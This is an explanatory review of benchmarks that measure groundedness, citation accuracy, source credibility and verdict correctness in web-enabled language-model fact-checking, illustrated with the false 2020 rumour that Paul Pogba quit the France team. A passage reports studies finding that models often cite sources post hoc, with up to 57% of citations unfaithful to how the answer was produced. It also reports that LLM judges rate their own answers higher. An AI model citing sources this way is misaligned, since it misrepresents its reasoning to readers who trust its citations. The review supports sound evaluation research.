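# Benchmarks for groundedness and source credibility in fact-checking with web-enabled language models

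## What it means for a fact-check to be grounded in a credible source

A web-enabled language model can search the web while it answers a question and cite the pages it used. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all do this, and people use them to check whether something they have heard is true. The reply normally contains a verdict (true, false, not enough evidence), an explanation, and links to pages as evidence. A reader who does not follow the links has to trust that the pages contain what the answer attributes to them and that their publishers are reliable. Researchers call the first property groundedness and the second source credibility. An answer can have either without the other, and an answer with both can still reach the wrong verdict.

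OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT search, *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, warns that citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect" and advises users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer. Benchmarks and audits apply the same check to hundreds or thousands of answers.

### A rumour about a footballer

In late October 2020, several Middle Eastern outlets reported that Paul Pogba, a Manchester United midfielder and practising Muslim, had quit the French national team because of remarks President Emmanuel Macron made about Islam after the murder of the schoolteacher Samuel Paty. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, traced the story from the website 195sports to The Sun in Britain, which popularised it, and then to the Indian broadcasters Republic and WION.

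The story that Paul Pogba had quit the France team was false. Manchester United's *United back Pogba over unfounded reports* (2020) reprints his statement of 26 October that the news was "100% unfounded" and quotes a spokesperson saying he was "fully committed to playing for his country". The Sun told Reuters that it had followed a sports website, and it updated its article and apologised (*Pogba denies quitting France team over Macron comments*, 2020). CaughtOffside's *Manchester United star Paul Pogba reported to have quit* (2020), which also passed on the rumour, put his total at 72 caps at the time. He finished with 91 and last played for France in 2022.

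*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the rumour to introduce CONFACT, its dataset of claims for which a web search returns contradictory pages. For Pogba, the search returned an article from the BBC and one from Mehr News Agency, based in Tehran. Judging by the headline in its web address, Mehr's article said that Pogba had quit international football after comments from Macron, with the word "report" at the end as a hedge. Ge and colleagues treat the BBC as highly credible. Media Bias Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, rates Mehr's factual reporting "mixed" and its credibility "low" in its entry *Mehr News Agency*.

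### From claim to verdict

The companies that run these systems all describe a similar search process, and an error at any stage can spoil the fact-check. In Google's documentation for Gemini, the model reads the prompt, determines whether a search would improve the answer, writes one or more queries, processes the results, and returns an answer with citations linked to specific parts of its text. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude may search repeatedly before it answers, typically running one to three searches for a single fact and sometimes ten or more for a comparison.

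The model may not search at all. Anthropic has Claude search for current or changing matters and answer directly where knowledge is stable, and a rumour from 2020 could fit either category. An answer from memory may well be correct, but the reader has no page to inspect.

If the model does search, the evidence it finds depends heavily on its queries. ChatGPT typically rewrites a question before sending it to a search provider. In OpenAI's example, a question about the latest cancer drugs that target CCR8 becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", and ChatGPT may send more specific queries after the initial results. This rewriting matters a good deal for a disputed claim, because "Pogba quits France Macron" and "Pogba denies quitting France" are both fair renderings of the same question but would probably return different pages. ChatGPT may also use saved memories about the user when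 it writes a query, so two people who ask about the same claim may receive different evidence.

A search returns more text than a model can usefully read, so the system has to select from it. In the setup Ge and colleagues describe, software splits the retrieved pages into short passages, and a ranking function keeps the few most relevant to the question, judged by subject or wording. The ranking doesn't measure whether a passage is true, and a split in the wrong place can separate a rumour from the correction printed beneath it. Some systems filter further. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write code that discards irrelevant results before it reads them, and developers can restrict the search to listed domains or block others.

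The model may drop a qualifier when it writes the answer. DNA India wrote that Pogba had "reportedly decided" to quit, and omitting "reportedly" would present a rumour as fact. The model may also add a detail from its training data that appears on none of the pages, or combine two pages into a sentence that neither supports.

The model then has to attach each link to the claim it supports. Google's sample answer about the 2024 European football championship links the sentence on Spain's win over England to Al Jazeera, and the sentence on Spain's record fourth title to UEFA. If the model swapped those links, both pages would still be real and relevant, but a reader might not find the stated fact on either. Claude's citations include up to 150 characters of the source text, which makes checking quicker, but such a short excerpt can omit a correction further down the page. Pages also change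 after a model has cited them. Alt News found that The Sun and the Mirror openly corrected their Pogba stories, while Republic and WION altered theirs without any clarification.

A model can reach the wrong verdict even when it has retrieved all the right pages. It may go by the number of sources on each side. Several outlets reported that Pogba had quit, but most were repeating someone else's report, and Pogba denied it. The model may also conclude that he quit when the pages only establish that newspapers reported it.

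### Four properties of an answer

Evaluators usually begin by splitting an answer into *atomic units*, the smallest factual statements they can check separately. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) excludes questions, instructions and remarks about the answer itself. It gives a separate label to "reported claims", statements attributed to others, because a checker otherwise tends to mistake mentioning a rumour for asserting it.

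*Groundedness* is the share of an answer's factual statements that its cited sources support, whether or not those sources are right. *Citation accuracy* is the share of citations whose own page supports the sentence they accompany. Suppose a model calls the Pogba claim false and supports this verdict with four statements and five citations.

| Statement in the answer | Page cited | Does that page support it? | Does any cited page support it? |
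|---|---|---|---|
| His club said he was committed to France | Mehr | No | Yes, the club's |
| He called the reports unfounded | Manchester United and Reuters | Yes, both | Yes |
| The Sun updated its story and apologised | Reuters | Yes | Yes |
| He played for France until 2022 | Reuters | No, the page dates from 2020 | No |

Under *pooled support*, a statement passes if any source cited in the answer supports it, and groundedness is 75%. Under *per-citation support*, only the source attached to the statement counts, and groundedness drops to 50%. Citation accuracy is 60%. Comparing groundedness scores from two studies requires knowing which rule each applied.

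*Source credibility* is how far one can rely on a publisher or page for accurate information. Evaluators usually take it from a rating list such as Media Bias Fact Check's. Vykopal and colleagues combine it with support into two measures: *credible groundedness*, the share of factual statements that at least one credible source supports, and *non-credible groundedness*, the share that a non-credible source supports. If the list counts Reuters as credible and has no entry for a football club, the statement about Pogba's commitment to France relies on an *unrated source*, and the answer's credible groundedness is 50%. That seems harsh, because a club's own website is a rather good source on whether one of its players has left his national team. *Source suitability* is the narrower judgement of whether a type of source is credible enough for the subject of the question.

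*Verdict correctness* is easier to define. An answer's verdict is correct if it matches a reference verdict, usually one that professional fact-checkers reached. The imaginary answer above has the correct verdict, regardless of how it scores on the other properties. Other short answers to the same claim show how an answer can have some of these properties without the others. In these examples, groundedness means pooled support.

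| Kind of answer | Example | Grounded? | Citations accurate? | Source credible? | Verdict right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded in a good source | "False. Pogba denied the reports", citing Reuters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grounded in a bad source | "True. Pogba quit after Macron's comments", citing Mehr | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| True but ungrounded | "False. Pogba played for France until 2022", citing Reuters' 2020 report | No | No | Yes | Yes |
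| Well sourced, wrong verdict | "True. The Sun reported that Pogba had quit", citing Reuters | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grounded, with the links swapped | "False. Mehr reported that Pogba had quit, but he denied it", with the denial linked to Mehr and Mehr's report linked to Reuters | Yes | No | One of two | Yes |

The answer that relies on Mehr gets full marks if an evaluation scores only groundedness. Scoring only the verdict would pass the answer whose sole link leads to a page older than the fact it is cited to prove. The answer based on The Sun's report makes an accurate statement and cites a sound source, but its verdict does not follow from that statement. Checking individual citations will not detect this error.

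An outlet's credibility is also different from the accuracy of any one article. An outlet with a poor record can print a correct football result, and Media Bias Fact Check advises readers to check articles from its "questionable" sources one by one. The Pogba story also spread beyond obscure sites; The Sun reported that the Mirror and Mail Online published it too. A rating describes an outlet's record, but a fact-checker needs to know about a specific page. *Credibility-aware grounding*, which means choosing, weighing and citing evidence with each source's credibility in mind, therefore involves more than a list of banned domains.

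### Scoring many answers at once

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is misleading when most claims are of one kind. CONFACT, for example, contains far more false claims than true ones, so Ge and colleagues report a second measure alongside accuracy.

A system might check 100 claims, of which 80 are false and 20 true, and label 15 of them true (10 correctly) and the rest false. *Precision* for the class "true" is the share of the system's "true" labels that are correct (10 out of 15, or 0.67). *Recall* is the share of the true claims that the system labelled true (10 out of 20, or 0.50). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.57. For the class "false", precision is 75 out of 85, recall is 75 out of 80, and F1 is 0.91. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the class F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.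 Here macro-F1 is 0.74 and accuracy is 85%. A system that labelled every claim false would still have an accuracy of 80%, but its macro-F1 would be 0.44 because its F1 on true claims would be zero.

Scoring whether a source supports a claim takes more work than scoring a verdict, because someone has to read the cited page. Large studies often use an *LLM judge* for this, a language model that scores another model's output. Vykopal and colleagues give their judge one statement and passages from the cited pages, and it labels the statement supported, contradicted or unverifiable. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) uses a judge to grade whole answers from 1 to 5 on how well they deal with the assumptions in a question.

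### Why fact-checking is a hard case

Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) observe in *CREPE* that people often build false assumptions into their questions, especially on unfamiliar topics. Linguists call an assumption of this kind, which the speaker treats as already agreed, a *presupposition*. Most question-answering datasets nevertheless take it for granted that every question has a well-defined answer. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) explain in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* that particular words or constructions, known as triggers, introduce presuppositions. "Regret" is a trigger in "Does Pogba regret quitting the France team over Macron?", because answering either yes or no concedes that he quit over Macron. The question "Did Pogba quit the France team over Macron?" leaves open whether he did.

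A listener who adjusts to the speaker's assumption *accommodates* it. Whether people do so depends heavily on how plausible the assumption is. In Sieker and colleagues' example, a listener will more readily accept that someone has to take a dog to the vet than that someone has to take a penguin. The Pogba rumour was plausible because he is a practising Muslim, Macron's remarks had caused offence, and footballers do sometimes quit their national teams.

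Accommodation does more harm when the model can search. Vykopal and colleagues warn that if the assumption passes into the queries, the search may favour low-credibility pages that reinforce it. A search for the reasons Pogba quit will tend to find pages that give such reasons, and the answer can be fully grounded in those pages even if he didn't quit.

A common remedy is to have the model extract a question's presuppositions and check each one before answering. Wang and colleagues point to the opposite failure, in which a weak checking step rejects whatever it cannot prove. Asked why Pogba denounced The Sun in October 2020, such a model would wrongly correct a user whose premise was true. A test containing only false claims cannot detect this failure, because a model that rejects every claim would pass.

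A separate problem is that a less credible source can match the claim's wording more closely. The claim in CONFACT is that Pogba had retired from the France team "in response to French President Macron's comments" about Islamist terrorism. In DNA India's story about the rumour, he decided to quit "International football in response to French President Emmanuel Macron's recent comments". In his denial, Pogba referred to "unfounded news" and "fake headlines" and never mentioned Macron or retirement. A ranking function that counts shared words would put the rumour well ahead of the denial. The answering model can make the same mistake after ranking. Ge and colleagues describe a model that had conflicting pages on whether climate change has made hurricanes more frequent, and followed the page that shared more keywords with the question.

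There may be no good page about a new claim. Before Pogba posted his denial, a search would have turned up the original reports and articles that repeated them, although CaughtOffside did note that neither the player nor anyone at the French football federation had confirmed the story. The right verdict at that point was "not enough evidence", and by the evening it was "false". A benchmark therefore has to date its reference verdicts and accept "not enough evidence" as an answer. For local claims, "not enough evidence" can remain the right verdict for much longer, because the only coverage may come from one or two small outlets, perhaps in a language the user does not read, and a rating list may include neither.

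## Benchmarks that supply the documents and check support

A wrong answer about Pogba could come from a poor search query, a poor ranking of the results, or the model misreading a good page. To isolate misreading, researchers give the model the documents or limit it to a fixed collection, and score only how it uses them. Every model then works from the same text, and researchers can repeat the test later even if the web has changed.

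### Attribution and citation scores

Much of this work starts from a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues defined in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (posted in 2021, published in a journal in 2023). A system's sentence meets the standard if the system also supplies a source, and an ordinary reader who knows the context would agree with the statement "According to this source, [sentence]." Like groundedness, AIS does not measure whether the sentence is true. Human annotators first check that they can understand the sentence, then compare it with the source. "He denied it" fails the first check if the reader can't tell who denied what.

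Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated the comparison in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, which introduced the benchmark ALCE. ALCE pairs questions from three existing datasets with fixed collections of text, using Wikipedia for two datasets and a large web crawl for the third. The model being tested answers from retrieved passages and cites them sentence by sentence. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, then computes two scores.

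*Citation recall* is the share of sentences that are fully supported by their own citations, read together. A sentence without a citation scores zero. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that belong to a fully supported sentence and either support it alone or are needed for the sentence's citations to support it together. The table applies both metrics to an invented answer with three sentences and four citations.

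| Sentence | Pages cited | Fully supported? | Citations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| His club said he was committed to France, and The Sun apologised for its story | Manchester United, Reuters | Yes | Both, because each page supplies half the sentence |
| Pogba called the reports unfounded | Reuters, Mehr | Yes | Reuters only, because Mehr adds nothing |
| He played for France until 2022 | None | No | None |

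Two of the three sentences have full support, so citation recall is 67%. Three of the four citations pass, so citation precision is 75%. Citation accuracy, the share of citations whose page supports the whole sentence on its own, is only 25%, because neither page cited for the first sentence covers all of it. Under the precision rule, the link to Manchester United would have failed as redundant if the Reuters page had also carried the club's statement, even though the link leads to the best source for that statement.

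Gao and colleagues found that even the best models of 2023 lacked complete citation support for about half their answers on ELI5, a set of open-ended questions from Reddit.

An automatic score of this kind depends on the model that does the checking. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tests these models on several existing datasets in which people had labelled whether a source supports a claim. A version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task reached a macro-F1 of only about 80% when classifying claims as attributable or not attributable. Li and colleagues examined more than 300 of the errors and found that most occurred because the model missed a fine detail or lacked information that the human annotators had seen.

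### Checking one fact at a time

ALCE's recall gives no partial credit to a sentence that is only partly supported. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by asking models to write short biographies, splitting each one into atomic facts, and calculating the share that Wikipedia supports. If a biography contains 30 facts and Wikipedia supports 21, its factual precision is 70%. ChatGPT averaged 58%. The score ignores omissions, so a biography consisting of a single supported sentence can get 100%.

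Unlike in ALCE, where the model is given the passages, a model tested with FActScore writes from memory and doesn't need to see the Wikipedia article used to check its claims. FActScore therefore measures truth against a trusted reference. The same calculation would measure groundedness if it used the pages an answer cites instead of Wikipedia.

*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops the fixed reference altogether. It contains about 1,000 prompts on 150 topics, drawn from real conversations with chatbots, and many of them concern matters that no single encyclopedia article covers. Its checking pipeline, VERIFY, has four steps:

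1. *Unit extraction.* A language model splits the response into units and sets aside those that nobody could verify.
2. *Decontextualisation.* It rewrites each remaining unit so that it makes sense alone. "He called them unfounded" becomes "Paul Pogba called reports that he had quit the France team unfounded".
3. *Evidence retrieval.* It writes search queries for the unit, sends them to a web search engine, and refines them over several rounds.
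4. *Labelling.* It marks the unit supported, unsupported if the evidence goes against it, or undecidable if the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

The labels feed into a hallucination score, for which lower is better:

H = (U + αD) ÷ √V

U is the number of unsupported units, D the number of undecidable ones, and V the total number of verifiable units. The weight α, between 0 and 1, makes an undecidable unit count for less than an unsupported one. If α is 0.5 and a response has 16 verifiable units, of which two are unsupported and four undecidable, its score is (2 + 2) ÷ 4, or 1.0. A response four times as long with the same proportions scores 2.0. Dividing by the square root of V penalizes the longer response for its greater number of errors, whereas a plain percentage would be the same for both.

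Llama 3.1 405B did no better than the 70B version. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's more subjective writing, which led to more units being labeled undecidable.

Unlike a fixed-document test, VERIFY can catch a false statement that a model copied from a bad page. But its score depends on what the search engine returns that day, and a low score may reflect a failed search by the checker. VERIFY also finds its own evidence, so it doesn't show whether the cited pages support the answer. Vykopal and colleagues later adapted the pipeline to account for source credibility.

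### FACTS Grounding

In December 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding, probably the best-known test in which the model receives a single document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was built. Hired writers took documents from the web on finance, technology, retail, medicine and law, and wrote a request for each that calls for a long answer. In one example, the document describes a robot that cleans skyscraper windows, and the user asks how such robots work and what will happen to the people who do the job now. The model also receives an instruction to use only the document.

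The documents average about 2,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and run to 32,000. Jacovi and colleagues discarded requests that needed creativity, specialist knowledge or mathematics, so that a failure would mean the model hadn't stuck to the text. The organisers published 860 of the 1,719 examples and keep the rest private so that developers can't train on them.

One of the two scoring stages is an eligibility check, which removes answers that dodge the request. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter could reply that the company "faced challenges". The document supports that answer, but it doesn't explain the fall. In the original version, an answer was ineligible only if all three judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) agreed that it was. The check lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash out of first place.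 A fact-checking benchmark needs a similar check, because otherwise a model could get a top score with an evasive answer such as "there are conflicting reports about Pogba".

In the grounding check, each judge then determines whether the document supports every claim in the answer that needs support. An answer fails if even one of these claims is unsupported. The final score is the percentage of answers that pass, averaged over the judges. Jacovi and colleagues used judges from three companies because models rated their own answers about 3% higher than those of other models.

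This all-or-nothing rule produces lower scores than a claim-by-claim measure would. If each answer contains 20 claims, and each claim has an independent 1.5% chance of being unsupported, about 26% of answers will fail. A FACTS score of 74% is therefore compatible with 98.5% of claims being supported. The stricter measure is arguably more relevant to a reader who will act on the whole answer.

The first results ranged from 61.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview to 83.6% for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. In December 2025 a second version became part of a larger suite, which *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes. The second version kept the prompts but used new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with revised instructions, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. The suite also tests answers about images, answers from memory, and answers found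 with a search tool. Google DeepMind (2025) released 3,513 examples across the four tests. Kaggle, a Google-owned platform, holds the private sets and runs the evaluations.

The table gives the grounding and search scores for a selection of the 15 models.

| Model | Grounding (%) | Search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 77.7 |
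| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 83.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 73.2 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 62.4 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 74.8 |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of about two points. Newer models did not reliably do better at grounding. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro, first in the suite overall, scored below its predecessor. The two models used as judges also ranked second and third. Averaging their verdicts reduces any favouritism but doesn't remove it. When tested against human labels, both judges were much better at recognising good answers than bad ones.

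The search column instead measures whether a model's final answer matches a reference answer. All models use the same search engine, and the judge doesn't look at citations. OpenAI's o3 found the right answer about three-quarters of the time, but barely a third of its answers on the grounding test passed. Someone choosing a model for fact-checking would therefore learn very little from its search score about whether its explanations match its sources.

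The top grounding score has risen slowly. GPT-5.2 led in late March 2026 with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks leaderboards. Developers have since replaced that model with newer ones.

### From one document to many

A fact-check usually draws on several pages, but FACTS Grounding supplies a single document or set of reviews. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to material as it passes between language-model agents. It covers three open-source deep-research systems, in which several agents divide up the work of searching the web and writing a long cited report. Searchers condense pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report.

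Hirsch and colleagues treated an agent's input as its supplied documents and assumed that the input was correct. They sorted the agent's faulty sentences into four types. A *hallucination* goes beyond the input. *Uncited input reliance* means that the sentence follows from a part of the input that had no citation. An *uncited output* has lost the citations that were in the input, and a sentence with *insufficient citations* has kept only some of those it needs. Human annotators chose the same label as the automatic method for 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

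Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences in the system MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a searcher that summarised all the results of a query together made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences. The systems run on different models, which may explain some of the difference, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a good score on a single document is a poor predictor of how well a model can combine ten.

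The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. Roughly 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. The rest were citation errors, in which the sentence followed from the agent's notes but lacked an adequate link for the reader to check. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited material and giving it the original excerpts instead of the researchers' notes raised citation recall by 5%.

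### Correct citations and faithful citations

A model may write an answer based on its training, then find a retrieved passage that agrees and link to it. This citation would score perfectly on every measure described so far because the passage supports the answer, even though the model did not use the passage to write it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call a citation *correct* if the source supports the statement, and *faithful* if the source also influenced what the model wrote. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) cites their finding that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in the settings they studied.

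Researchers can't tell from the finished answer alone whether a model used the supplied passages or its memory, so they change the passages and see how the answer changes. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a swap test. The experimenter picks a value that appears in both the answer and the passages, such as the year 2022, replaces it throughout the passages with a false one, such as 2019, and has the model answer again. The model used the passages if the new answer gives 2019, and relied on memory if it still gives 2022. The experimenter discards answers that contain both years or neither, and excludes cases where the question mentions the value.

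*ProvenAI* (2026) instead removes a source and checks whether the answer or its citations change. This method is simpler, but it can miss a source the model used if another page contains the same information, which is very common in news coverage. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses activation patching, which alters a model's internal signals to find out which components affect the output. One worry behind that work is that a model may choose citations by shallow cues, such as a name that appears in both the question and the document.

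Most systems that search the web for themselves have not been tested this way. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) points out that the papers introducing three well-known search agents (Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search) report answer quality but not how many citations are faithful.

An unfaithful citation misrepresents how the model reached its verdict, even when the page supports the sentence and the reader can verify it. A model that decides from memory and then looks for links that agree will do the same when its memory is wrong or out of date, and it has no memory of a rumour that began this morning. Its good citations on old claims are therefore poor evidence of how it will handle new ones.

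The swap test is also awkward for fact-checking, because a model must repeat the planted falsehood to pass. A model that recognised 2019 as wrong and kept to 2022 would be counted as ignoring its sources, even though it might have read them carefully and disbelieved them.

### When the supplied document is false

FACTS Grounding includes the same preference in its rules. Jacovi and colleagues state that a model must not use outside knowledge, even when that knowledge conflicts with the document. This is sensible for summarising a contract. But if the document is Mehr's article, an answer that repeats the rumour passes, while one that adds Pogba's public denial fails because the denial isn't in the article.

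Supplying more documents does not always help a benchmark catch contradicted claims. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) points out that measures such as FActScore rely on pooled support, so a claim can pass even when other documents contradict it. In one of the paper's examples, an answer gets a perfect score because every claim has at least one supporting document, although four of the six claims also have a document that contradicts them.

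Their alternative compares each claim with each document separately and reports two measures, both of which are better when lower. The first is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. On 100 questions with contradictory evidence, this share was about 51% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and instructions to give a balanced answer barely changed it. The second measure takes, for each claim, the number of contradicting documents divided by the number that either support or contradict it, and averages the results across claims.

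This detects the conflict but gives every document the same weight. Suppose a search on Pogba returns three articles that repeat the rumour that he quit and one that carries his denial. The claim that he quit scores 0.25 because one of the four documents contradicts it, while the claim that he did not quit scores 0.75. Lower scores are better, so the false claim gets the better score. An answer that some outlets reported his departure and that he denied it would score a perfect zero, since Liu and colleagues count a document as supporting a claim if it supports part of it. That answer is accurate but doesn't say whether he quit, which requires knowing which of the four pages to believe.

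## Benchmarks that score verdicts on fact-checked claims

Professional fact-checkers have worked out which pages to believe for many thousands of claims. A benchmark can give a model one of these claims without the fact-check and compare its verdict with the fact-checkers' verdict. An answer that faithfully repeats a false page will fail. A model may still pass by guessing, especially if most of the claims are false, so more rigorous benchmarks also score the evidence.

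### FEVER

In 2018, James Thorne and colleagues introduced FEVER, whose design later benchmarks followed. A system had to label each claim supported, refuted or "not enough info", and return the Wikipedia sentences that supported or refuted it. The FEVER score gives credit for a supported or refuted claim only if the label is right and the system has retrieved a complete set of evidence. For example, if a claim needs one sentence for the town where a player was born and another for the country the town is in, a system that returns only the first gets no credit, even if its label is right.

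*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) points out that people wrote FEVER's claims specifically for the dataset and that Wikipedia was the only source of evidence. Systems tested on FEVER therefore never had to search the open web or deal with unreliable publishers.

### AVeriTeC

AVeriTeC keeps FEVER's conditional score but uses claims that real people made and real fact-checkers examined. The original dataset has 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, added 1,215 for a public competition and describe how annotators prepare each one:

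1. One annotator takes the main claim from a fact-checking article and rewrites it so that it makes sense alone.
2. Another breaks the check into questions, answers them with the help of the article and the web, and chooses a verdict.
3. A third sees only the claim, the questions and the answers, and chooses a verdict independently.

If the two verdicts differ, new annotators repeat the last two steps, and the organisers discard the claim if the verdicts differ again. The possible verdicts are supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. In one example, the politician Morgan Griffith said in 2020 that the United States had reduced greenhouse emissions in previous years. The annotators' answers show that emissions fell between 2007 and 2017 but that carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018, so the verdict is cherry-picking.

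All the evidence must have been on the web before the claim was made. This rule excludes the published fact-check, but it can also exclude a later denial such as Pogba's.

The organisers supply a collection of web pages for each claim so that teams don't have to pay for a search engine. In 2024, the collections averaged 955 pages. Each includes the annotators' sources and many distractors, which the organisers found by changing the names, dates or events in the claim. In a test on 20 claims, searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for six claims, searching with model-written questions found it for nine, and searching with the annotators' questions found it for 16.

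A verdict counts only if the system's evidence is close enough to the annotators'. In 2024 the organisers measured closeness by word overlap, which had almost no correlation with human ratings of how well the evidence covered the reference. One set of evidence contradicted the reference figures but still scored well because the wording was similar.

In 2025 they switched to an LLM judge, which splits the annotators' evidence into atomic facts and calculates the share that the system's evidence supports. A correct verdict earns the point only if that share exceeds 0.5. Suppose the reference evidence on Pogba contains four facts: his denial, his club's statement, The Sun's apology, and The Sun's reliance on a sports website. A system that calls the claim false gets the point if it finds three of these facts, but not if it finds only the apology.

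The judge's scores correlated with human ratings of coverage at about 0.40, a clear improvement, though the agreement was still loose. Switching from word overlap to the judge also changed the ranking of the systems. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) reprints both scores for the same entries. The organisers' baseline ranked first under word overlap with 0.50 but fell to 0.20 under the judge, while Ullrich and Drchal's own system rose from fifth to first.

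*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the latest edition, which covers claims that combine text with an image.

| Edition | Test claims | Evidence measure and minimum | Winner | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, text | 2,215 | Word overlap, 0.25 | 63% | 11% |
| 2025, text | 1,000 | LLM judge, 0.5 | 33.2% | 20.2% |
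| 2026, text and image | 352 | LLM judge, 0.3 | 54.6% | 11.4% |

These percentages do not show a trend, because the claims, the measure and the minimum all changed. In 2025, each system also had to run on a single graphics card and average no more than a minute per claim.

The evidence rule affects which system wins. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists verdict-only accuracy on AVeriTeC's development claims as 75.2% for the system HerO and 72.4% for the system InFact. In the 2024 competition, which used different claims and applied the evidence rule, InFact won with 63% and HerO came second with 57%. The verdict-only figures are also less impressive than they look, because labelling every development claim "refuted" would have scored 61%.

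Systems do badly on the two rarer verdicts. In 2025 none scored above 0.1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence, and the 2026 winner scored zero on "not enough evidence". Some teams never predicted these verdicts and lost little by it, because refuted claims made up 72% of the 2025 test. A high overall score is therefore almost no evidence that a system can recognise a rumour that nobody has yet confirmed or denied.

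AVeriTeC's main score also does not measure whether the cited page supports a system's answer or whether the source is credible. It compares the system's evidence with the annotators' evidence, not with the cited page. For each of the top four systems, Schlichtkrull and colleagues separately checked 20 answers that an automatic test had failed to confirm. The cited pages supported all 20 of the winner's answers but only 12 of the fourth-placed system's. Quora was among the most common sites in the 2024 collection and Reddit in the 2025 one, and a matching fact from either counts as much as one from the New York Times.

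### PolitiFact claims, with and without search

Most teams competing on AVeriTeC built their own pipelines. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, including versions with the companies' own search tools. They used 6,137 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had rated between 2007 and October 2024. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", or answer that it lacked enough information.

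In one condition, the models saw only the claim and who made it. In the other, they also received summaries of PolitiFact articles, which software picked from a database of about 24,000 by similarity to the claim. The table gives macro-F1 for both conditions. Two Gemini models appear twice because DeVerna and colleagues ran them with and without search.

| Model | Type | Claim only | With six summaries |
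|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Standard | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | Standard | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Standard | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Standard | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | Standard | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Standard | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Standard | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Standard | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Standard | 0.14 | 0.38 |
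| o1 | Reasoning | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Reasoning | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o Search | Search | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini Search | Search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Reasoning and search | 0.25 | 0.88 |

Reasoning raised the scores of some models, by an average of 0.06, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did slightly worse than the standard model. Search roughly tripled GPT-4o's score but lowered both Gemini scores. DeVerna and colleagues call the gains from search moderate, which averages over this difference. One Gemini model returned links in only 14 of 6,137 answers and the other returned none, which DeVerna and colleagues take as a sign that the models struggled to retrieve useful pages. The instructions for Gemini may have contributed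 to the lack of links, since they limited its output to a label and a justification in a fixed format.

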